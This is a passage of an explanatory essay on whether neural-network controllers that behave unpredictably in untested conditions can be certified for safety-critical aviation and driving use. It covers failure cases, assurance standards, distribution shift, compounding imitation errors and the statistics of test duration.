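# Whether AI systems that behave unpredictably in novel situations can be certified for safety-critical use

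## What certification requires and how learned controllers differ

Certification is a formal decision that a system meets its safety requirements for a stated use. A public authority makes that decision for an airliner, while the manufacturer makes it for a car sold in the United States, under a legal duty to take reasonable care. In both cases, someone has to show how the machine will behave before the public depends on it. This is difficult for a learned controller, which is a component, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system or directly informs the steering. Engineers fit its behaviour to data or practice runs instead of writing it out as instructions. A learned controller can score very well in tests and still act wrongly in conditions that the tests did not include. The question is whether such systems can still be certified for uses in which a wrong action may kill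 people, and if so, on what evidence.

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, for example, steers an aircraft along the runway centreline using images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line, and a handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in more than 4,000 half-minute flight simulator runs, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft began up to 8 metres off the line and had ten seconds to reach it. It met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway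 in 9.1%.

Some causes of the failures were easy to guess, such as dim early-morning light and an intersection where a second runway interrupts the markings. A less obvious cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the image on clear afternoons and made the steering erratic. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. The errors came from the network rather than the handwritten controller, which met the requirement in every failing case once it received true positions instead of the network's estimates. Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82 or 83% and, in the better version, cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the problem at the intersection remained.

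TaxiNet was a research prototype, and nobody proposed to certify it in that state. A regulator can easily reject a system that fails 45% of its tests, but would find it harder to judge a network that passes all of them because nobody thought to test for the shadow.

### Who decides, and when

Before approving a civil aircraft for service, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the designer to show that each system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure stay within acceptable limits. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, an aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can carry AI.

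European countries use type approval for cars, which means an authority must check a model against common technical regulations before the maker may sell it. These regulations are agreed at the United Nations and now extend to driverless cars. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, but it has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify the agency and the owners, which is how recalls begin, and breaches of the law can cost it up to $27,168 per violation. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers and so has an interest in the comparison, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify", and says many makers find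 the American one more stringent.

Self-certification covers only what the written standards cover. When asked about aftermarket seat covers, NHTSA replied that no standard applied to them, so their maker had nothing to certify but still had a general duty to keep its products free of safety defects. A learned driving function with no applicable standard would be in the same position, and the first official judgement of its behaviour might come after an accident.

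### One in a billion

Aviation has the most explicit scale for how safe a system must be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts each way a system can fail into one of five classes by its effects, and limits how often each failure may occur in all but the mildest class. The classes correspond to five design assurance levels, A to E, which set how rigorously engineers must develop and check each component.

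| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10,000,000 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
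| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

One event in a billion flight hours is one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s the British authorities working on Concorde took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. That left a budget of one in ten million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

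10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed under this scheme have proved acceptably safe in service. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Software fits awkwardly into this scheme because it does not wear out. Aviation authorities approve airborne software mainly under the DO-178C standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's statement that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Level A therefore means that people have specified, written and checked a program with the greatest rigour in the standard, not that anyone has shown it to fail less than once in a billion hours. Approval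 depends on whether an inspector can follow how the engineers got from the requirement to the code, and an inspector cannot do this with a learned controller.

### How ordinary software earns approval

Engineers start from what the aircraft needs, derive high-level requirements for the software, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At each step they record links in both directions, so an auditor can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and any line of code to the requirement that justifies it. The engineers also write tests from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs.

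Passing those tests is not enough because, as a NASA tutorial (2001) on the previous edition of the standard explains, tests drawn from requirements cannot confirm that the code does nothing else. For example, one programmer writing software to monitor a stop light may define "red is on" to mean that the red lamp is lit, while another may define it to mean that the green and yellow lamps are both off. Both versions satisfy the requirement in ordinary operation, but they give opposite answers if all the lamps go dark. A tester who has seen only the requirement does not know which version the software uses.

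Developers therefore also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. At levels A and B, the tests must take every branch in the program each way it can go, but level C does not require this, according to *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer*, a page from the test tool vendor Verifysoft. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test has reached a piece of code, either the tests or requirements have a gap or the code should not be there.

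None of this proves a program correct, and NASA presents coverage only as a way of judging when testing is enough. Coverage is informative because the structure of handwritten code follows the programmer's reasoning, with each branch written for a case the programmer thought of.

### Where the method breaks down

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers can write a requirement for the whole system, as Boeing did with its 1.5 metres, and refine it into a required accuracy for the network's estimates. But nobody can derive the value of a particular weight from the 1.5 metres, or name the requirement that a given weight serves, and the FAA describes these links between requirements and weights as "broken".

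This problem is worse in large networks, but small ones have it too. The runway-tracking network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a much smaller network, with 32 units in its hidden layers, that maps an 8-by-16-pixel image directly to a rudder command. The small network is easier to analyse mathematically, but its weights can't be traced to requirements either.

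In learned controllers, data replace the missing low-level requirements. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, trace the new chain from high-level requirements to data and performance requirements, and then to the datasets. They find that a gap remains between this chain and what the network does. For example, a thousand photographs of a runway at noon don't specify how the network should treat shadows.

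The program that runs the network on the aircraft's computer is ordinary software. Engineers can trace it by the usual methods to the network's mathematical definition, but they cannot trace that definition to the requirements above it.

Structural coverage fails less visibly, because the measurement still reaches 100%. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early work on testing neural networks, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, which was enough to execute every line of their code. In the three networks that steered cars, however, those inputs strongly activated only 2.5 to 3.9% of the neurons, the network's elementary units. The code performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so it has few branches for a test to miss. The weights encode what a programmer would have written as separate cases.

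*DeepXplore* proposed measuring how many neurons a test suite activates instead of how many lines of code it runs. This is a better measure, but it is easy to satisfy. Starting from twelve images, a purpose-built search method activated every neuron counted in the driving networks in about ten seconds. The count excluded the fully connected layers, whose neurons are hard to activate. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a network can remain vulnerable to trivial manipulations of its input even after a test suite has covered all its neurons. Researchers have since devised stricter measures, including a version of MC/DC for networks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that such tests can point to systematic errors, but criticises coverage methods of this family for ignoring that a network draws statistical inferences. No measure yet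 gives inspectors the kind of information about a network that they get about a program from branch coverage.

Conventional assurance also assumes that the designer can explain every aspect of the design. Safety engineers need those explanations to work out how each part might fail and what would follow. The FAA warns that a neural network's anomalous behaviour may not even be identifiable. TaxiNet's designers could explain the camera, the network's layout and the training procedure, but they could not have found the shadow problem by inspecting the weights. Researchers found it only when they plotted thousands of runs against the time of day and then compared the images.

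Learned controllers also make the rule against single failures harder to meet. Designers meet it by duplicating critical components and making the duplicates different, so that one fault does not disable both. This gives limited protection even for handwritten programs. Daniels and Tudor recall a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed together more often than the experimenters expected. Two networks that learned from the same photographs may well fail on the same inputs, and Luettig and colleagues leave open how designers could ensure that models differ in every relevant respect, from training data to internal layout.

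Machine learning also proceeds by repeated trial on data, whereas aviation standards call for documents and formal gates between phases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this conflict as recurring across aviation uses of AI. European and US bodies are drafting guidance for learned components, such as SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), whose draft stopped at level C. A maker may also offer a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

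### Learned and learning systems

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. With a learned system, the authority can examine the exact version that will fly. If the maker retrains it on data from service, the new version goes through assurance again. Repeating assurance is slow and costly, as Luettig and colleagues point out, but models need regular updates to keep up with a changing environment.

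A learning system has no fixed version to examine. Its maker would have to assure the learning process or build checks into the operating environment, which the FAA considers a subject for research. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE excludes these adaptive systems. The certification debate and the discussion below mainly concern learned systems.

### Three senses of "unpredictable"

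Freezing a network removes one kind of unpredictability and leaves others, which people often run together.

A system may be random, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives the example of models that choose their outputs by sampling, so repeating a test may give a different result. The paper also treats trained networks in general as violating the assumption of determinism, but this is too broad for networks used in steering. A frozen network such as TaxiNet's performs fixed arithmetic, so it returns the same estimate when given the same image.

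A system may instead be deterministic but not foreseeable. The shadow caused systematic errors, and a given image would have produced the same error every time, but no one could have predicted the network's output for that image without running the network.

The condition may also be untested, which happens with ordinary software too. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020. But the mistake was in the program's text from the start, and a careful reader could have found it in an afternoon. A network has no such text to read, so when nobody has tested a condition, usually nobody can foresee the outcome either. That combination is a much greater obstacle to certifying a learned controller than randomness is.

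Makers try to contain the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which they intend a system to work. TaxiNet's domain might have been this runway in daylight, in any weather, which would clearly include the afternoon shadow. Luettig and colleagues observe that a network's performance is limited by the distribution of the data for which engineers have established that performance, and that nothing guarantees this distribution covers the whole domain in the requirements.

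## Why good test results do not guarantee safe behaviour in new conditions

Supporters and critics of certifying learned controllers agree that a good test score does not guarantee good performance in conditions outside the test. They disagree about what other evidence would be enough. That depends partly on how much performance differs between the test and the new conditions, and why.

### What a test score measures

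Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and measure the finished network's error on it. With enough test data, this gives a good estimate of the network's average error on further inputs from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the estimate as a contract about a model's overall performance on future data from the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs and how often each occurs.

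An average error rate can hide a cluster of failures. A network that steers a taxiing aircraft and errs on 1% of images may err on scattered single frames, which would hardly disturb the steering, or on every frame from one clear afternoon. Any guarantee based on the test results also no longer holds when inputs come from a different source, such as another airport or a new camera. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a system and those in which it is used. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, expect that the distributions in training and use will seldom match in real applications.

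A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a share e of the inputs in service is of a kind that nobody tested, then

failure rate in service = (1 − e) × tested failure rate + e × failure rate on new inputs.

Suppose a network fails on one tested input in a million. In service, one input in ten thousand is unlike those tested, and the network fails on a tenth of these. The familiar inputs then cause just under 1 failure per million inputs, and the new ones cause 10 (0.0001 × 0.1). The failure rate in service is therefore about eleven times the tested rate. Improving the network on familiar inputs barely helps, since eliminating those failures entirely would only lower the total from about 11 per million to 10.

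The calculation is stricter for aviation, where the limit is one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. If one in ten hours flown in untested conditions ended in catastrophe, those conditions could make up no more than one flight hour in 100 million, or one hour in about 11,400 years of continuous flying. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and many new conditions are harmless. But neither the real figure nor the share of hours spent in untested conditions can be estimated from a test set, because both depend on inputs that the test set lacks. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to reduce the damage by handing control to something safer.

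### How far performance can fall

Real conditions rarely divide so neatly into tested and untested. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't need the division:

error in use ≤ test error + distance between the two distributions + difference in correct answers.

The last term covers cases where the right response to the same input changes, as when a road marking means different things in two countries. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small. The distance is the important term, and Tian (2024) gives a convenient form of it, called total variation, in the university slides *Lecture 2*. Total variation is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in testing and its probability in use. A model's extra errors come from inputs that it gets wrong and that have become more common. Those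 inputs are one such set, so their gain in probability cannot exceed the total variation.

In the example above, the distance is e, and the bound is 101 failures per million, compared with the 11 calculated directly. The bound is higher because it allows for the possibility that the system fails on every new input.

To use this bound, a regulator would need to know the distance, which nobody can estimate accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. A sample of 100,000 images, for example, will probably miss a condition that occurs once in a million images. Ben-David and colleagues therefore propose a weaker distance that engineers can estimate from samples. An engineer trains a classifier to tell test inputs from service inputs, and the worse it does, the closer the two sources are. The estimate needs a margin for sampling error, which shrinks slowly as the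 sample grows. By their formula, reducing this margin to one in ten thousand at 95% confidence would take about 90 billion unlabelled samples from each source, even for the simplest family of models. That is a worst-case guarantee, and practical estimates may do better. A more basic problem for the maker of a new aircraft is that there are no service inputs to sample yet.

None of this explains why a network fails on so many new inputs when a person would cope with most of them. Experiments suggest several causes.

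### Incidental cues

A network that learns from examples will use anything in the input that predicts the right answer, whether or not it is relevant. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a driving model whose camera view includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. The model learns to brake only when the light is on, and its error on recorded drives is low. When it drives alone, no human presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the model never brakes. A model that could not see the dashboard would have to watch the road, and would drive better.

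Much larger robot models have the same weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined three general-purpose controllers trained on data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a drinks can instead. The spoon and can tasks came from different parts of the collection.

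In a test on a real robot, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a model called π0 on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera position A with instruction C, and the other paired position B with instruction D. When they gave the model instruction D with the camera in position A, it carried out C. It had learned to choose the task by camera position and ignore the instruction.

They trace the problem to how robot data accumulate. Each research group records a few tasks from a few camera positions, so the position predicts the task. When two sets of recordings share no tasks or positions, the strength of this link is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and positions within the two sets, in bits. With one task and one position per set, C is 0 and the strength is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions per set, C is 8 and the strength is a third. The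 link disappears when the two sets overlap completely.

A million more episodes of the same kind would therefore leave the shortcut in place. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. Changing the training method can also help. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) greatly reduced the drop in performance when the camera angle, lighting or background changed, but did not eliminate it.

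Researchers disagree about what causes these failures in driving. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), a reply to the brake-light paper, argues that they come mainly from a controller's influence on its own future inputs, a mechanism discussed below, and that describing them as mistakes about causes is confusing. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) finds the problem unsolved, whichever explanation is used. Its examples include driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and others that repeat their previous action. Each case has needed either its own fix or an expert to correct the controller as it runs, which is labour-intensive. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another, so an assessor can't treat the repair of one shortcut as evidence that others are absent.

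### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts, which makes shortcuts harder to manage. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

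D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many networks score equally well, and the training data do not contain enough information to single out one, so chance determines which one training produces. In the brake-light problem, by contrast, the data themselves favour the wrong rule, so every copy would tend to learn it.

The ordinary test score did not reliably predict how well a copy of the system handled pixelation, so a maker who trains many copies and keeps the highest scorer may not get the one that handles it best. Success against one kind of image corruption also did not reliably predict success against another, so choosing the copy that handles fog best may not improve performance in glare.

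D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system intended for real use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had almost identical confidence levels on photographs from the four familiar camera types, but clearly different levels on those from the unfamiliar one. If a manufacturer retrains an approved network using the approved procedure, the new network may behave differently in the conditions that the standard test omits.

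### Small changes with large effects

A network can also fail on inputs very close to ones it handles correctly. For example, a single unit might read an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If every pixel with a positive weight is brightened by 1% of full brightness and every pixel with a negative weight is darkened by the same amount, a person would hardly notice. But the 10,000 effects add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to alter the answer. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01 in size.

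Real networks stack many such units, so the sum is only a rough guide, but it explains why tests with random noise can miss a change that an attacker can calculate from the weights. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) connect this vulnerability with a general sensitivity to minor changes in the data. They also point out that physical machines always depart slightly from their training conditions, through sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration. Some of these unintended departures may happen to shift the input in a direction to which the network is sensitive.

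In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on direction in driving models. They tested six published models and one of their own on turns at junctions, using three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. For three of the models, they selected turns that the model normally completed and rotated the car 4 degrees in one direction as it entered the junction. One model then failed 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and the third 14 of 44. Rotating the car the other way caused no failures, and moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

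The rotation changed the car's actual heading as well as the camera image, so this was not purely an error of vision. Still, few people would say that entering a junction 4 degrees off line puts a car in a new situation. Gao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on turns that the models had failed. They rotated each planned path to cancel the car's current heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, and 36 of 71 turns then succeeded. With corrections of the same size in random directions, only 3 succeeded.

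### Errors that lead to more errors

When a network is tested on recorded driving, each new image comes from where the human driver steered the car, whatever the network would have done. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that such a test never exposes a model to the consequences of its own actions. On the road, a network that lets the car drift receives images from a position that the training data may not cover.

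Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much errors can compound when a network copies an expert. Suppose the network drives a car and errs on a share ε of its decisions in situations that the expert reaches. If errors have no after-effects, the expected number of errors in a drive of T decisions is Tε. But the first error may take the car somewhere the expert never went, and there the network may err on every remaining decision. The probability of a first error during the drive is at most Tε, and the drive can contain at most T errors, so the expected number of errors is at most T²ε.

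For example, a controller that steers five times a second makes 300 decisions a minute. If ε is one in 10,000, isolated errors would average 0.03 over one minute, while the bound allows up to 9. Over ten minutes, the figures are 0.3 and 900. The bound is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that in some problems errors do grow with the square of time.

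In the same paper, Ross and colleagues tested a remedy in a racing game. A controller learned to steer a kart from a human player's laps on a track that floats in space, so a steering error could send the kart over the edge. More laps from the player did not reduce the falls, because good laps look alike and contain no recoveries. The researchers then let the controller drive, had the player label the right action for each situation it reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. They named the method DAgger, and it remains a standard remedy.

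Later theory made the problem look worse in one respect and more manageable in another. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied controllers whose outputs vary continuously, as a steering angle does. They proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with time, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. At 5% growth per decision, an error would increase more than two-million-fold over 300 decisions, although a real car would leave the road long before that.

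Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices can prevent errors from growing exponentially. One is for the controller to carry out a short sequence of actions before it takes a new observation, which works if the machine is stable without control. The other is to disturb the expert during the demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries. This also works for machines that are unstable without control, provided the expert can stabilise them. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that no learning method can rule out exponential growth if the demonstrations on such machines are undisturbed.

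A conventional controller beneath the network can also limit the damage. In Lippi's analysis (*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, 2026), such a controller keeps the machine stable, so the network's errors push it only a bounded distance from its intended course. Lippi demonstrated this in a simulation of a single joint.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on current driving models. Four of the published models also had scores on NAVSIM, a popular test in which a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded frame. Under a strict rule, 86 to 95% of their planned turns succeeded. When the same models drove the simulated car themselves, they completed 9 to 68% of turns, even under a looser rule. Replays of the recorded human drives passed in 88 to 100% of cases. Nine in ten failures involved no collision with another vehicle.

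One model's errors led to further errors. When it planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its path strayed more than a metre from the human's in 2 to 3% of frames. This rose to 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself.

Scores on recorded data can help rank driving models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between models' scores on NAVSIM, which uses recorded data, and their scores on a benchmark in which they drive for themselves. But certification depends on how well a model drives, and every model in a nearly correct ranking could still drive much worse than its score suggests. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore treats scores on recorded data as auxiliary indicators.

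Small improvements in test results are even less trustworthy than rankings. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated one driving planner in 12 training runs. Error on recorded drives fell in 6 of the runs, but all four measures of simulated driving got worse in all 12. A manufacturer that approved updates based on error on recorded drives would have released 6 updates that each performed worse in simulation than the version it replaced.

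Training a model on its own mistakes still helps. Gao and colleagues began with an open-source lane-keeping model that completed 19% of turns in one simulator. Further training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and DAgger, a method that trains the model on its own mistakes, raised it to 76%. The model also improved in two simulators it had never trained in, from 11% to 56% in one and from 3% to 47% in the other.

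The engineers then deliberately pushed the car off course at junctions and trained the model to recover. It learned to handle 23 of 27 such pushes, while a model trained for equally long without them handled 14. But it completed no more ordinary turns in any of the three simulators, and did worse in one. The training had taught it to correct the deviations the engineers chose, which evidently differed from those the model produced itself.

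### The gap between simulator and reality

If a controller's faults appear only when it is driving by itself, and those faults can kill, most of the testing has to take place in a simulator. The simulator adds another source of distribution shift. For example, a simulator that did not render shadows would not have revealed the shadow problem in Boeing's taxiing network.

Gahlawat and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can differ from real conditions. Its scenes may be too few or too simple, so the controller is not trained on the conditions it will meet. Its physics may also be wrong, for instance in how it models grip or actuator response. They consider these physics errors perhaps the largest source of distribution shift, and random disturbances such as gusts can make them worse.

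The junction experiment indicates how much a result can depend on the simulator. It used three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, all built from recordings of real driving.

| Share of turns completed (%) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
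| Gao and colleagues' own model | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

An assessor using only HUGSIM would rank WA-JEPA first, while one using only AlpaSim would rank it second from last. The simulators contain different turns, which may account for part of the disagreement, but the human drives passed at similar rates in all three. Five models also did better on the simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results, averaging 64% there against 36% on the other two. Software outside the network also affects results. When Gao and colleagues changed the software that makes the car follow the planned path on Odyssey, their own model completed half as many turns. They did no road tests, so nobody knows which simulator comes closest to real driving.

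Gahlawat and colleagues propose to control the gap instead of measuring it. They add a conventional adaptive controller that continually corrects for the difference between the machine's predicted and actual motion. Under stated assumptions, they prove a limit on how far the distribution of the machine's real states can drift from the predicted one. Earlier controllers of this family have flown on a Learjet and on a NASA scale model of an airliner. But the limit applies to motion and would not protect against an unexpected shadow in a camera image.

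### Whether larger models narrow the problem

Since 2020, developers have increasingly started from large pretrained models, which learn from a huge general dataset before being trained for a specific task. D'Amour and colleagues had already compared ResNet-50 with 30 copies of one such model, a larger network first trained on far more images. On pixelated photographs, the larger network averaged 55.5% correct, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, and the standard deviation between copies was smaller, at 0.8 points against 2.4. On low-contrast photographs, its average was also much higher, at 46.2% against 9.1%, but the standard deviation was larger, at 1.9 points against 0.8.

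This is a real gain. An equally large gain for the imaginary network at the start of this discussion would roughly halve its failure rate on new inputs, which would lower its overall failure rate from eleven times the tested rate to about six times.

Recent controllers have not solved the problem either. Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, completed 66% of turns on the simulator its developers had used, but only 28% and 42% on the other two. The retrained lane-keeping model matched or beat it on all three, although the difference was clearly larger than chance only on Odyssey. Gao and colleagues had adjusted just 5% of the lane-keeping model's parameters. Practice on the states a controller itself produces seems to have mattered more here than scale.

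The variety of the training data determines whether a model learns shortcuts. A larger dataset helps when it happens to include the variation that matters, and developers can add that variation deliberately once they know what it is.

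## The view that they cannot be certified for the most critical uses

Several researchers conclude that no authority can properly certify a learned controller for a function whose failure could destroy an airliner. They argue that testing cannot show such failures to be rare enough, because some dangerous conditions are too rare to turn up in any feasible amount of testing. For ordinary software, inspecting the design makes up for this limitation, but a trained network has no design that anyone can inspect in the same way.

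The argument about testing first concerned handwritten programs, not neural networks. Two papers set it out in 1993: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a controller has the same small probability p of failing dangerously in every hour of use. Its chance of running n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn). To get a 95% upper limit on p, an assessor looks for the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

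e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n.

Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The same rule gives the hours of testing needed for each of aviation's design assurance levels that has a failure-rate limit.

| Level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 100 units running nonstop |
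|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |
| B | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |

Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running ten copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see a single failure. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini argued that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it even odds of running another 1,000. The 1,000-hour record does not support a forecast of a billion failure-free hours.

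Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could complete the necessary tests in 16 days. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, and its computer usually has little capacity to spare. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the system's answers are judged correctly. Doubt about the simulator is serious for learned driving, where the same model can do well in one simulator and badly in another.

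### The sum for cars

Road vehicles have a much easier target. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

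A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would cover that distance in 12.5 years. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites NHTSA's 2024 death rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to about 252 million miles.

The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, and so about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers, but objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters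 little here, since a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have more than 40 deaths in 5 billion miles, and the 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution.

A more practical objection appears in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. One contributor asked why the calculation used only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A reply distinguished judging a fleet already in mass use from deciding whether to allow mass use. Using the larger fleet would produce the evidence sooner, but it would expose the public to the cars before anyone knew whether they were safe enough.

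### Many rare hazards, and software that keeps changing

Testing also makes a system safer much more slowly when its failures have many causes. Suppose a controller fails once in ten million hours. If a single hazard is responsible, testers will find it after about ten million hours, and correcting it removes the whole risk. If a thousand unrelated hazards each cause a failure once in ten billion hours, the total rate is the same, but the first failure exposes only one hazard, and correcting it lowers the rate by 0.1%. Finding half of the hazards would take about seven billion hours.

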